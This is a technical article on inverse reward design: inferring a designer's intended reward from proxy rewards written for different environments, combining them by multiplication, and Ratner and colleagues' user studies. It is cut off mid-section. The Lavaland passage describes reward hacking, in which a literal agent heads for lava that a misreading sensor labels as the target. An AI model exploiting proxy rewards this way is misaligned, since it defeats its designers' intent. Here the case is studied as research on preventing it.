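# Inferring one reward function from proxy rewards designed for different environments

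## Designed rewards as evidence about the intended reward

A reward function assigns a number to what an agent does, and planning and reinforcement-learning algorithms look for the behaviour with the highest total. People mostly write reward functions by trial and error. The designer writes one, watches what it makes the agent do in a few test situations, and adjusts it until the behaviour looks right. An agent that uses inverse reward design (IRD) treats the resulting reward as evidence about what the designer wanted, and infers a probability distribution over the objectives that could have led her to write it.

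The idea extends to a designer who has one objective but writes a separate reward for each test environment. She might tune a robot arm's reward once in a kitchen full of glasses and again in a room with a person in it. The agent then has several pieces of evidence about the same objective, and they can conflict.

### Environments, features and rewards

The usual mathematical model of a task is a Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a time limit, and a reward. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, He and Dragan (2021) call an MDP without its reward an environment. It describes how the world works but not which outcomes are good. In their driving task, each environment is one arrangement of obstacles and other cars on the road. An environment that a designer uses to check what a reward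 makes the agent do is a training environment, written $M$.

Features are the quantities a reward can depend on, such as cells of grass crossed, distance to the nearest car, or the price of a flight. A trajectory $\xi$ is a sequence of states and actions, and $\phi(\xi)$ is the list of feature totals along it. A linear reward gives each feature a weight. If $\theta$ is the list of weights, the return of a trajectory is the weighted sum of its feature totals, $\theta \cdot \phi(\xi)$. For example, if grass has a weight of −3, crossing four cells of grass lowers the return by 12.

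Linearity is a simplification, but still a common one, according to *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), because it keeps the inference tractable and easy to explain. It can fail badly if the features are wrong. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), which introduced IRD, gives the example of a robot whose features are the red, green and blue values of the ground. Probably no weighting of these three values comes close to what the designer wants from the robot.

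An agent that optimises a reward $\theta$ in an environment $M$ has feature expectations $F(\theta, M)$, the feature totals it collects on average. If rewards are linear in the features, the agent's expected score under any other reward is the dot product of that reward's weights and $F(\theta, M)$.

The true reward, $\theta$, is the one the designer intends. The agent never observes it. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) points out that the designer herself knows it only implicitly and has to turn an intuition into numbers. The numbers she writes down are the proxy reward, $\tilde\theta$.

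Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018), in *Active Inverse Reward Design*, illustrate the gap between a designed reward and the intended one with a flight-booking assistant. Alice wants cheap flights, but she would pay \$5 to avoid a layover and \$3 to avoid a red-eye (a flight with an overnight leg). Her first proxy penalizes only price, at −1 per dollar, and the assistant picks a \$6 flight with a stop. She adds −5 per stop, the assistant correctly picks the \$7 nonstop flight, and Alice thinks she has finished. However, her true weights on price, stops and red-eyes are (−1, −5, −3), while her proxy's weights are (−1, −5, 0). She forgot about red-eyes because the assistant had never wrongly picked one. When choosing from the next set of flights, it buys a cheap red-eye that she did not want.

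Alice checked only which flight the proxy picked from one list, but an assistant that takes the proxy literally assumes the zero means she is indifferent to red-eyes.

### A model of how designers choose proxies

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that a designer is more likely to choose a proxy if the behaviour it causes in its training environment scores well under the true reward. They compare inferring the true reward from a proxy to interpreting speech. Someone who hears "some of the apples are red" usually concludes that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant all of them would have said so. The listener considers what else the speaker could have said, and an inverse reward design (IRD) agent similarly considers what other proxies the designer could have written.

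In other models, such as the one in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), the proxy is independent of the environment given the true reward. Under IRD, the training environment explains much of the designer's choice of proxy. Alice, for example, wrote a zero for red-eyes because of the flights she happened to be looking at.

As a formula, the probability that a designer with true reward $\theta$ writes the proxy $\tilde\theta$ for the environment $M$ is

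$$P(\tilde\theta \mid \theta, M) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\,\theta \cdot F(\tilde\theta, M)\big)}{Z(\theta, M)}, \qquad Z(\theta, M) = \sum_{\tilde\theta'} \exp\big(\beta\,\theta \cdot F(\tilde\theta', M)\big).$$

$F(\tilde\theta, M)$ is what the agent collects when it optimises the proxy. The product $\theta \cdot F(\tilde\theta, M)$ is the value of that behaviour to the designer, the proxy's true return. The normaliser $Z$ adds up the same expression over every proxy $\tilde\theta'$ that she could have written, which makes the probabilities sum to one. (If the weights can vary continuously, the sum becomes an integral.)

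The remaining symbol, $\beta$, is the designer rationality. At $\beta = 0$ the designer picks proxies at random. As $\beta$ grows, she increasingly picks the proxies with the highest true return, and in the limit she picks only those. Its size is meaningful only relative to the scale of the rewards, since doubling every weight in $\theta$ and halving $\beta$ leaves the formula unchanged. Mindermann and colleagues use 0.5 with weights between −9 and 9. They warn that $\beta$ may need tuning to the application, because too low a value wastes information and too high a value can lead to overfitting.

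Bayes' rule then turns the model around. The agent starts with a prior $P(\theta)$ over true rewards and multiplies it by the likelihood:

$$P(\theta \mid \tilde\theta, M) \propto P(\tilde\theta \mid \theta, M)\,P(\theta).$$

A small made-up case shows the formula at work. A robot has to cross a yard. It can go round on dirt (six cells) or straight over the grass (four cells). The designer has just two proxies to choose from, one for each route, and she writes the one that sends the robot round. Consider two candidates for her true reward. Under candidate A a dirt cell costs 1 and a grass cell costs 3, so the dirt route returns −6 and the grass route −12. Under candidate B every cell costs 1, and the returns are −6 and −4. With $\beta = 0.5$, the probability that she writes the dirt proxy is

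$$\frac{e^{-3}}{e^{-3}+e^{-6}} \approx 0.95 \ \text{ under A}, \qquad \frac{e^{-3}}{e^{-3}+e^{-2}} \approx 0.27 \ \text{ under B}.$$

Her choice favours A by about 3.5 to 1. The odds would be about 56 to 1 with $\beta = 2$ and even with $\beta = 0$. The dirt route returns −6 either way, so the numerators are the same in both fractions. All the evidence comes from the normaliser, which reflects how well she could have done with the other proxy.

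### Why the normaliser is expensive

The yard example had two proxies, but a real designer can choose from a very large or infinite set, and every proxy in that set adds a term to $Z$. Each term contains feature expectations, so the agent has to solve a planning problem to find how it would behave under that proxy. The agent can't leave $Z$ out, because $Z$ depends on the candidate $\theta$. Without it, a reward that scores every trajectory highly would look like a good explanation of any proxy.

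Statisticians call a likelihood like this doubly intractable because there are two normalisers, one over proxies and one over true rewards. A NIPS reviewer of *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) confused them, and thought it very strange that the normalising constant should run over proxies when the one in Bayes' rule runs over true rewards. (The reviewer updated the score after the authors clarified the passage.) The constant in Bayes' rule is the same for every candidate $\theta$ and, as Mindermann and colleagues note, takes no additional planning. Ratner and colleagues sample from the posterior with the Metropolis algorithm, which compares only two candidates at a time, so this constant cancels but the sum over proxies remains.

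Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try two approximations. In the one they label Sample-Z, the agent draws a finite set of proxies, plans for each, and adds up only those terms. They found that it helped to include the candidate $\theta$ itself among the samples. In MaxEnt-Z the agent gives up on summing over proxies and integrates over trajectories instead:

$$Z(\theta, M) \approx \left(\int \exp\big(\theta \cdot \phi(\xi)\big)\,d\xi\right)^{\beta}.$$

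This is the normaliser from maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, an older method for inferring a reward from demonstrations of good behaviour. With this substitution, $\beta$, which represents trust in the designer, can also be read as a number of demonstrations. The agent solves the training environment with the proxy, records the feature expectations, and then infers the intended reward as if it had watched $\beta$ expert demonstrations with those feature expectations.

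The computation required is a practical limit even in small test domains. Mindermann and colleagues normally use a million candidate true rewards, which is feasible because the designer chooses among only a handful of proxies at a time. To compare this with the full version of IRD, where every candidate is also available as a proxy, they had to cut the number of candidates to 10,000.

### What a proxy leaves undetermined

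The proxy's own weights appear in the likelihood only inside $F(\tilde\theta, M)$. Two proxies that cause the same behaviour in $M$ are therefore the same evidence, however different their numbers look. Alice's −5 per stop is an example. Any penalty above \$1 would have made the assistant pick the \$7 nonstop flight from that list, so an IRD agent learns that this flight was a good choice and does not learn that a layover is worth \$5. All the rewards that produce the desired behaviour in an environment make up its feasible reward set, and Alice could have written any of them. (There is a small wrinkle. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model the agent as slightly noisy, more decisive when the stakes are larger, so doubling every weight in a proxy does change the behaviour a little. Ratner and colleagues assume an agent that follows the best trajectory exactly, and then it changes nothing.)

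Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the stronger claim that two rewards that would produce similar behaviour in training should count as equally likely to be the true one. Their formula satisfies this only roughly. In the yard example, the robot goes round by the dirt whether the true reward penalises grass by 10 or by 3, yet the likelihood of the dirt proxy is nearly 1 with a penalty of 10 and 0.95 with a penalty of 3.

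For one kind of feature the statement is exact. Call a feature unseen if no behaviour in the training environment could change its total. Lava on a map without lava is the obvious case: every route crosses zero cells of it. More generally, suppose that every proxy makes the agent collect the same amount $c$ of feature $u$. Separate that feature's weight $\theta_u$ from the rest of the true reward, with $\theta_r$ for the other weights and $F_r$ for the other feature expectations. The likelihood becomes

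$$\frac{e^{\beta\theta_u c}\,\exp\big(\beta\,\theta_r \cdot F_r(\tilde\theta, M)\big)}{\sum_{\tilde\theta'} e^{\beta\theta_u c}\,\exp\big(\beta\,\theta_r \cdot F_r(\tilde\theta', M)\big)}.$$

The factor $e^{\beta\theta_u c}$ does not depend on the proxy, so it comes out of the sum and cancels, leaving no term that contains $\theta_u$. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that shifting all the features in the training environment by a constant does not change the posterior. The result also holds for MaxEnt-Z.

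The likelihood does not depend on the intended weight of a feature that is absent from training. If lava is absent, then given the other weights, the agent's belief about lava does not change after it reads the proxy, whether the designer wrote 0, −5 or +5 for lava. Raising $\beta$ does not help, since $\beta$ only multiplies a term that cancels. Mindermann and colleagues list among the limits of their method that it cannot infer the weight of such a feature.

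The proxy also leaves true weights uncertain in two similar but less extreme cases. If two features always take the same value in training, the proxy gives evidence about the sum of their true weights but not about how to split it. A feature can also vary in training without the designer's final choice revealing much about its weight. Red-eye flights are an example. Mindermann and colleagues remark that even a person who knew only that Alice dislikes layovers would struggle to say whether she prefers a cheap red-eye to an expensive daytime flight. In this case, the posterior on her red-eye weight is wide, though not perfectly flat.

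### Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested IRD in a gridworld called Lavaland, where a robot moves in four directions over cells of grass, dirt, lava and target. The true reward favours reaching the target quickly, staying off the grass and avoiding lava. The training map is 70% dirt and 30% grass, with no lava. The test map is 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. They measured the fraction of runs in which the robot touched lava on the test map. The baseline is a literal agent that optimises the proxy. The IRD agent has two versions, one for each approximation of the normaliser.

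"Inverse Reward Design" tests four conditions. In the simplest, the robot has one indicator feature per terrain type, including lava, which is an unseen feature in the sense above. In the paper's illustration of this condition, the literal agent drives straight through the lava to the target, and the IRD agent goes around it.

The next condition imitates reward hacking, where an agent collects reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. The robot has two sensors, each with indicators for grass, dirt and target. The sensors always agree on the training map, but on the test map one reads lava as grass and the other reads it as the target. The literal agent may head for the lava if it is closer than the real target. The IRD agent treats rewards that rely on either sensor as equally likely, and it went to the lava less often than the literal agent. In the illustrated run, it goes to the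 real target, which both sensors identify as the target.

The other two conditions replace each cell's terrain indicators with a noisy 50-dimensional observation whose distribution depends on the terrain, and the simulated designer forgets that lava exists. In one condition, the proxy is a linear fit to raw observations from 1,000 samples of the three familiar terrains, with rewards of +1 for target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. The IRD agent still avoided lava, and the results were close to those with indicators. In the other condition, a classifier first labels every cell as grass, dirt or target, and the proxy puts weights on the labels. Every method did worse in this condition. The classifier must give lava one of the three labels, and there is a fair chance that it labels at least one lava cell as a target.

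IRD leaves the lava weight where the prior had it, so the inference alone does not keep the robot out of the lava. The caution comes from the planner, which in these experiments chose the route that did best in the worst case among rewards sampled from the posterior. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) later got a similar effect by subtracting the variance of the reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that a robot that plans this way also avoids good surprises, such as an unfamiliar pot of gold.

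The Lavaland result also dates from 2017 and comes from a toy world for which no person designed a reward. In the conditions with indicators, the experimenters drew the proxy at random. That may matter little for a measure that counts only lava, but it means that Lavaland does not test whether real designers choose proxies in the way the likelihood assumes. Another reviewer of *Inverse Reward Design* described the experiments as "simple toy MDPs" and asked for a real-world problem with a reward from a human. The paper lists the computation needed for planning, the linear rewards and the error model among its limitations. The error model treats a designer's mistakes as independent noise, but a designer with a systematic blind spot would keep making the same mistake.

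### From one proxy to several

A second training environment can provide evidence about features that the first did not test. If it contains lava, some proxies will send the robot through the lava and others will send it around, so the designer's choice of proxy gives information about lava. Ratner and colleagues chose the training environments for their gridworld study so that none contained all the features, reasoning that robots in practice also encounter only some features in each environment. A self-driving car, for example, does not face every kind of weather, traffic and road in one test.

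When two environments share features, though, their proxies can point to different true rewards. A designer who tunes a single reward for all the environments has to resolve such conflicts herself, because a change that corrects the behaviour in one environment can break it in another. If she writes a separate proxy for each environment, the agent has to work out how to combine the evidence from them.

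There are three main ways to combine proxies from different environments. The product rule, which Ratner and colleagues use, assumes that the proxies are independent given the true reward and multiplies the prior by one likelihood per environment. A joint model links the environments. He and Dragan, for example, score one proxy by its true return summed over all of them. In *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021) treat conflict between proxies as a sign that at least one of the likelihoods is wrong. They propose a conservative rule that keeps some probability on what each proxy suggests.

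## Multiplying the evidence from each environment

The product rule is Bayes' rule with one added assumption about how the designer works. Suppose she has written the proxies $\tilde\theta_1, \dots, \tilde\theta_N$ for the environments $M_1, \dots, M_N$. The chain rule of probability splits the likelihood of the whole list into one factor per proxy, and Ratner and colleagues start from the result:

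$$P(\theta \mid \tilde\theta_{1:N}, M_{1:N}) \propto P(\tilde\theta_1 \mid \theta, \tilde\theta_{2:N}, M_1) \cdots P(\tilde\theta_N \mid \theta, M_N)\,P(\theta).$$

Here $\tilde\theta_{2:N}$ stands for all the proxies from number 2 to number $N$. In the last factor, proxy $N$ depends only on the true reward and its own environment. Each earlier proxy may also depend on the ones after it in the list, so proxy 1 could depend on everything else the designer wrote. Almost nothing has happened yet, because the chain rule holds for any probability distribution. (Almost, because the chain rule alone would let each proxy depend on all $N$ environments, and this equation lets it depend only on its own.)

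The real assumption comes next. Ratner and colleagues take the proxies to be conditionally independent given the true reward, which lets them delete the other proxies from every factor:

$$P(\tilde\theta_i \mid \theta, \tilde\theta_{i+1:N}, M_i) = P(\tilde\theta_i \mid \theta, M_i).$$

That leaves the product rule, in which each factor is the ordinary IRD likelihood for one environment:

$$P(\theta \mid \tilde\theta_{1:N}, M_{1:N}) \propto P(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^{N} P(\tilde\theta_i \mid \theta, M_i).$$

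Proxies can be conditionally independent and still resemble each other. Two proxies by the same designer usually will, because she has the same objective in mind both times. Conditional independence assumes that this is the only reason, so someone who already knew her true reward and the layout of the kitchen could not predict her kitchen proxy any better by looking at her living-room proxy.

This is plausible if she starts afresh in each environment, but less so if she carries her old settings over and adjusts them, or forgets the same feature every time. In the yard example, one choice of the dirt proxy favoured a grass-averse designer by about 3.5 to 1. If she chooses it again in a second, identical yard, the product rule raises the odds to about 12.5 to 1, and after five yards they are above 500 to 1. But if she just copied her first proxy into the other four yards, the copies add no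 evidence and the odds should stay at 3.5 to 1.

Researchers make the same assumption when they infer rewards from demonstrations. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, multiply one likelihood per environment because they assume the expert's trajectories are independent given the reward and the dynamics. The assumption is arguably safer for demonstrations, because an expert who walks through a second maze has no earlier reward settings to copy, as a designer would.

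### Computing the posterior

It is easier to see what the agent computes after taking logarithms:

$$\log P(\theta \mid \tilde\theta_{1:N}, M_{1:N}) = \log P(\theta) + \sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\beta\,\theta\cdot F(\tilde\theta_i, M_i) - \log Z(\theta, M_i)\Big] + \text{const}.$$

For a candidate $\theta$, each environment contributes how well the designer's proxy did there when scored with $\theta$, minus a measure of how well she could have done with other proxies. The agent computes $F(\tilde\theta_i, M_i)$ by planning once with each proxy in the environment it was designed for.

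For the normaliser, Ratner and colleagues use a version of Sample-Z. They assume that proxies lie in the unit hypercube, meaning that every weight is between 0 and 1, and average over $K$ proxies $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_K$ drawn at random from this cube:

$$\hat Z(\theta, M_i) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\exp\big(\beta\,\theta\cdot F(\theta_k, M_i)\big).$$

The cube has volume 1, so the average estimates the integral directly. The sampled trajectories don't depend on the candidate $\theta$, so the agent can store their feature totals and reuse them for every candidate. The agent solves $K+1$ planning problems per environment, and then scoring a candidate takes only dot products and exponentials.

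The estimated normaliser is too small for a candidate under which none of the sampled proxies does well. This makes the candidate look like a better explanation of the designer's choice than it is, and the error can recur in every environment in the product. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add the candidate itself to the sample, so that the sum includes at least one behaviour that is good under that candidate. This requires solving a new planning problem for every candidate in every environment.

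With the normalisers in hand, the agent samples from the posterior by the Metropolis algorithm. From its current candidate $\theta$ it proposes a nearby one, $\theta'$, and computes the ratio of their posterior probabilities:

$$a = \frac{P(\theta')}{P(\theta)}\prod_{i=1}^{N}\frac{P(\tilde\theta_i \mid \theta', M_i)}{P(\tilde\theta_i \mid \theta, M_i)}.$$

If $a$ is at least 1, the agent moves to $\theta'$. Otherwise it moves with probability $a$ and stays put if it doesn't move. Over a long run, it visits each region of reward space in proportion to that region's posterior probability. Each extra environment adds a ratio to the product, so the computation per step grows only linearly with the number of environments.

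In a new environment, Ratner and colleagues have the robot take the trajectory with the highest expected reward under the posterior. With linear rewards, $\mathbb{E}[\theta\cdot\phi(\xi)] = \mathbb{E}[\theta]\cdot\phi(\xi)$, so the robot can average the sampled weights and plan with that average, the posterior mean. In later work, He and Dragan judged their method by how well the posterior mean performed, using simulated designers who worked either on one environment at a time or on all of them together.

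*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (2024) credits Ramachandran and Amir (2007) with proving that optimising the posterior mean reward minimises the expected loss from following the wrong policy. This holds because the loss is the best achievable return minus the robot's return, and the robot's plan affects only the latter. Kleine Buening and colleagues add a stronger guarantee for the case where every environment in a set has a plan that loses nothing under any reward the posterior still allows. Planning with the mean is then optimal in all of those environments. Outside that case, the mean can hide important uncertainty about the reward. Ratner and colleagues acknowledge that it disregards this uncertainty, and they mention risk-averse planning as an alternative.

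### Why multiplying narrows the answer

A reward that produces the desired behaviour in two environments has to be in both feasible reward sets, and so in their intersection. (Ratner and colleagues count a reward as feasible if its best trajectory is within a small tolerance of the desired one, but in grid worlds they require an exact match.)

The product rule approximates this intersection. To see how, define regret $\rho$ as the true return that an agent loses by optimising a proxy when it could have optimised the true reward. Dividing the top and bottom of the IRD likelihood by the exponential of $\beta$ times the best achievable return gives

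$$P(\tilde\theta \mid \theta, M) = \frac{\exp\big(-\beta\,\rho(\tilde\theta;\theta,M)\big)}{\int \exp\big(-\beta\,\rho(\tilde\theta';\theta,M)\big)\,d\tilde\theta'}.$$

As $\beta$ grows, the likelihood falls to zero if the proxy's behaviour is worse than the best available under the candidate $\theta$, because the regret is positive. If the behaviour is the best available, the numerator is 1 and the denominator tends to the share $s$ of possible proxies that would have done equally well, so the likelihood tends to $1/s$. Apart from ties, $s$ is the same for every candidate in the feasible set, because they all have the same best trajectory. The limiting likelihood is therefore constant inside the feasible set and zero outside it. When the agent multiplies several of these likelihoods, only the candidates inside every feasible set remain, and their relative probabilities are the same as in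 the prior.

With a realistic $\beta$, a candidate slightly outside one set keeps some probability, and candidates well inside a set get slightly more probability than those near its edge.

Multiplying by the likelihood from an environment with no information about a feature leaves the agent's belief about that feature unchanged. For example, a map without lava does not alter what the agent inferred about lava from another map. The agent can therefore learn each weight, or each trade-off between weights, from whichever environments tested it.

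Theoretical work has studied intersections like this for demonstrations, where an expert's behaviour takes the place of the proxy. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) considers a learner that observes an optimal expert in several environments. The rewards consistent with one observed policy are those that satisfy a set of linear inequalities, so they form a region with flat sides. The rewards consistent with all the observations form the intersection of these regions. If the learner picks one reward from the first region, the expert's behaviour in a second environment can prove that choice wrong.

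Amin and Singh also describe ambiguities that remain no matter how many environments are used. Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number changes no decision in any environment, so behaviour can't reveal the scale of the rewards. An agent whose reward is zero everywhere has no reason to prefer one action to another, so the zero reward is consistent with any behaviour and remains in every intersection.

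The normaliser makes the IRD likelihood better than a plain intersection in this respect, as it did in the yard. Under the zero reward all proxies are equally good, so $s = 1$ and the likelihood is 1. Suppose a tenth of all possible proxies would have produced the behaviour that the designer chose. A candidate reward under which only this behaviour is optimal then has a likelihood that approaches 10 as $\beta$ grows. After five such environments, its combined likelihood is about 100,000 times that of the zero reward.

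An intersection can only shrink as sets are added. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, prove this for demonstrators with different, declared levels of skill, and they give an exact condition for when one more demonstrator makes the joint set strictly smaller. (A Bayesian posterior is a bit less orderly. It narrows on average, but a surprising proxy can widen it.)

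How far the set shrinks depends on how different the environments are. Earlier work found that two or more experts in different environments can determine the reward up to a constant. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an easily verified rank condition that is necessary and sufficient for this, and extends the analysis to rewards that are linear in features. Under some conditions, the data suffice to train an optimal agent for a new environment even though the reward remains ambiguous. Experts who discount future rewards at different rates can supply further constraints, according to the literature review in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025).

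Kleine Buening and colleagues illustrate the difference new environments make. Their maze world has three goal squares and some lava, and the expert always walks to the nearest goal. Someone who watches her in the same maze a thousand times will learn about only one goal. By changing the maze between demonstrations and combining the evidence, their algorithm located all three goals and most of the lava.

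All of this assumes that the sets overlap. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that they can fail to overlap even if the designer makes no mistakes. For some tasks, each environment has a suitable reward, but no single reward works in all of them. When such a reward does exist, an algorithm in the same paper finds it in polynomial time. The product rule assumes that one true reward exists, and what it infers when the proxies conflict is a separate question.

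### Grass and mud

Suppose a designer wants a robot to avoid grass and mud, but only if the detour is short enough. Let $g$ be the number of extra steps she would accept to avoid one grass cell, and $m$ the number for one mud cell. We can measure both in steps because only the ratios between the weights affect the robot's decisions. Before the robot reads any proxy, it treats all values between 0 and 10 as equally likely for both $g$ and $m$. To keep the numbers simple, let $\beta$ be very large, so that the feasible sets have sharp edges.

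One training map has grass but no mud. The designer's proxy makes the robot take a detour of one extra step to avoid a grass cell, but makes it cross the grass when the detour would take two extra steps. If this is what she wants, crossing a grass cell is as bad as taking between 1 and 2 extra steps. The other map has mud but no grass. There the robot takes a detour of three extra steps to avoid a mud cell but doesn't take one of five, so crossing a mud cell is as bad as taking between 3 and 5 extra steps.

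The likelihood from the grass map does not depend on $m$, nor the one from the mud map on $g$. Their product is positive only where both conditions hold, which is 2% of the original range of possibilities. This also bounds the ratio $m/g$ between $3/2 = 1.5$ and $5/1 = 5$, so the penalty for mud is 1.5 to 5 times the penalty for grass, although neither map contained both terrains.

An obvious alternative is to infer a posterior from each map separately and take an equal mixture of the two, so that the agent believes each posterior with probability one half. The results are quite different:

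| Distribution | Mean cost of grass | Mean cost of mud | Probability that mud costs more than grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grass map alone | 1.5 | 5 | 85% |
| Mud map alone | 5 | 4 | 40% |
| Equal mixture | 3.25 | 4.5 | 62.5% |
| Product | 1.5 | 4 | 100% |

Each separate posterior contains information about only one of the two costs and has the prior's full range for the other. The mixture keeps both wide ranges. It puts just 15% probability on the region where both costs are right, and it no longer bounds their ratio.

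This affects what the robot does. Suppose it has to choose between two routes of equal length, one with a single mud cell and one with two grass cells. If it plans with the mean of the product, it expects a penalty of 3 steps for the grass and 4 for the mud, so it takes the grass route, which the product gives a 7/8 probability of being the better one. If it plans with the mean of the mixture, the penalties are 6.5 steps for the grass and 4.5 for the mud, so it takes the mud route. The mixture also leads to a mistake on the grass map itself. Its mean penalty for a grass cell is 3.25 steps, so the robot takes the two-step detour that it refused when planning with the designer's proxy.

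Hinton (2002) gives the general reason in *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence*, a paper about models of images and other data. A product of distributions can be much sharper than the individual distributions, whereas a mixture cannot be sharper than them. Each factor in a product can constrain different dimensions, and the product then constrains all of them. A factor can even put most of its probability on wrong answers, as long as the other factors favor different wrong answers. The two maps are an example, since the grass map leaves the reward for mud unconstrained and the mud map leaves the reward for grass unconstrained.

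Hinton multiplies complete distributions, whereas the product rule multiplies likelihoods and uses the prior once. An agent that multiplied its $N$ separate posteriors would count its prior $N$ times. Here the prior is flat, so counting it $N$ times would not change the result.

The comparison flatters the product in that the two proxies are compatible. The case for mixtures rests on proxies that conflict.

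### Two studies with human designers

A designer who sees both maps at once could easily write one reward for them, for example with a penalty of 1.5 for grass and 4 for mud. Separate proxies are meant to help with harder problems. Ratner and colleagues proposed that people find it easier to write a good reward for one environment at a time, and they tested this with participants recruited in the United States through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks.

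The first study had 30 participants and used grid worlds in which a robot could move in eight directions over coloured terrain. Participants set the weight of each terrain with sliders. In the independent condition, they saw five training environments one at a time and wrote a reward for each. In the joint condition, they saw the same five environments together and wrote one reward for all of them. The experimenters showed participants the trajectory that a hidden true reward produced and asked them to reproduce it, so participants did not have to decide what the robot should do.

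Because the experimenters knew the hidden reward, they could compute the robot's regret, the amount of true reward it lost, exactly in 100 random test environments. In the independent condition, the robot planned with the posterior mean from the product rule. In the joint condition, it took the participant's single reward literally. Independent design significantly reduced both regret (p < .01) and the time taken (p = .04). Participants also rated each process on a six-item questionnaire about speed, ease and frustration, with a mean rating of 5.49 for independent design and 2.35 for joint design.

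One objection to this comparison is that the independent condition has both separate rewards and an agent that treats rewards as evidence, while the joint condition has neither. Ratner and colleagues therefore also ran IRD on the single reward. They multiplied the same single-environment likelihoods, using the same proxy in every factor, and had the robot plan with the mean of the resulting posterior. As expected, this lowered the regret of joint design, but independent design still had significantly lower regret (p < .001). So the inference accounts for part of independent design's advantage, and the separate rewards also contribute.

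A weakness of this study is that every participant did the independent condition first and joint design second. Ratner and colleagues note that this may have slightly disadvantaged their method, because participants had practised by the time they reached joint design. If practice was the only effect of the order, the result is stronger than it looks. But people also get tired or bored, and someone who has just solved five small problems may be more annoyed by a large one. Because the order was fixed, the data can't separate these effects.

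The second study is better in this respect, because Ratner and colleagues counterbalanced the order after a pilot showed strong learning effects. They had 60 participants design rewards for a simulated Jaco robot arm with seven joints, in a room with a table, a vase and a person. The four features measured how close the robot's hand came to the person's head, the person's torso, the vase and the table. Participants again adjusted sliders to reproduce a trajectory, and could simulate the arm after each change.

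The results had the same pattern. Independent design took less time (p < .01), was easier to use (p < .0001) and had lower regret than both the literal joint reward and the joint reward with IRD (p < .0001). Since the order now varied, order alone probably doesn't explain the first study's result.

Averaged over the two domains, independent design took 51.4% less time than designing one reward for all the environments. It also had 69.8% less regret in test environments and an ease-of-use score that was 84.6% higher. The score more than doubled in the grid worlds, so it must have risen by less than 84.6% with the arm.

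These differences are large, but the experiments vary whether people write one reward or several, not how the agent combines the several rewards. They therefore can't show that multiplication did better than another rule would have done with the same proxies. The support for multiplication in particular comes from the argument about feasible sets.

### When separate design helps most

Ratner and colleagues then ran three more grid-world studies, each with 80 participants, to find out which properties of the problem affect the advantage of independent design. On average, independent design took 25.7% less time than joint design and led to 43.6% less regret, a smaller advantage than in the main studies. The advantage was clear under some conditions and almost absent under others, so the conference abstract's wording, that independent design "compares favorably" with joint design, fits these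 results better than "outperforms", which appears in another version of the abstract.

The first of the three varied the size of the feasible reward sets. The experimenters sampled many groups of five environments and computed the average size of each group's five feasible sets and the size of their intersection. They then picked one group for each combination of large or small average size and large or small intersection, and assigned 20 participants to each group.

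In the independent condition, people spent less time on an environment when its feasible set was large (p < .0001), which makes sense because more slider settings were acceptable. The authors expected a large intersection of the feasible sets to shorten joint design too, because a participant there needs one setting that works in every environment. The direct test was inconclusive (p = .11), but in the broader analysis of both conditions, people finished sooner when the intersection was large (p < .01).

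Regret showed the opposite pattern, as the intersection argument predicts. It was lower with small feasible sets and with small intersections, lowest when both were small and highest when both were large. It is hard for the designer to find a proxy in a small feasible set, but once she does, few rewards remain that could be the true one. If the intersection is large, even a perfect set of proxies leaves the agent with many candidates that imply different behavior on new maps.

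Independent design still had lower regret overall (p < .0001). The improvement was clear with large feasible sets but smaller and not significant with small ones. Ratner and colleagues conclude that their method works best when a good reward is easy to find for each environment alone but hard to find for all of them together. However, a single randomly chosen set of five maps represented each of the four categories, so some of the differences could come from peculiarities of those maps.

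Another study varied how many of the five terrains appeared in each environment. As Ratner and colleagues had predicted, independent design had an advantage over joint design when each environment contained three or four terrains, and the two methods were about equal with two or all five. When every environment contains all five terrains, the designer has to get all the weights right each time, so splitting up the problem doesn't make it easier. With only two terrains per environment, such as grass and mud, the trade-offs are so simple that joint design is easy too.

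The evidence for this pattern is strongest in the ratings, where the advantage at three and four terrains remained significant after correcting for 28 pairwise comparisons (p < .0001 and p < .02). The differences in time and regret did not remain significant after this correction, although more targeted tests, planned in advance, supported them.

The last study varied the number of environments from three to nine. The experimenters removed maps from the original set of five or added new ones, screening out additions that would have made the problem trivial. They had no clear prediction, because more environments should make a joint reward harder to find but also mean more separate rewards to write. Independent design had lower regret (p < .01) and better ratings (p < .0001) across the range. It saved a significant amount of time with five environments but not with three, seven or nine.

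That makes the method less appealing as a way to save time, because real robotics projects often have far more than nine test environments. Ratner and colleagues suggest that it will be most useful where each test of a reward is slow or expensive, for instance on physical hardware, because it would reduce the number of tuning rounds designers need. They did not test this, and they leave the problem of choosing a manageable subset from a large collection of environments to future work.

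## Modelling all the environments and the designer together

The product rule assumes that the designer starts afresh in each environment and wants exactly the same thing in all of them. But real designers often tune a single reward until it works in all the environments, or want slightly different things in different ones. A joint model builds one of these possibilities into the likelihood, so that the agent doesn't mistake its effects for evidence about the true reward.

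### One proxy for the whole set

He and Dragan describe an engineer who tunes a reward on a few environments, comes across a new one where it fails, adds that one to the set, and revises the reward until it works on the whole set again. The result may be a compromise between environments, so they score it by its total true return:

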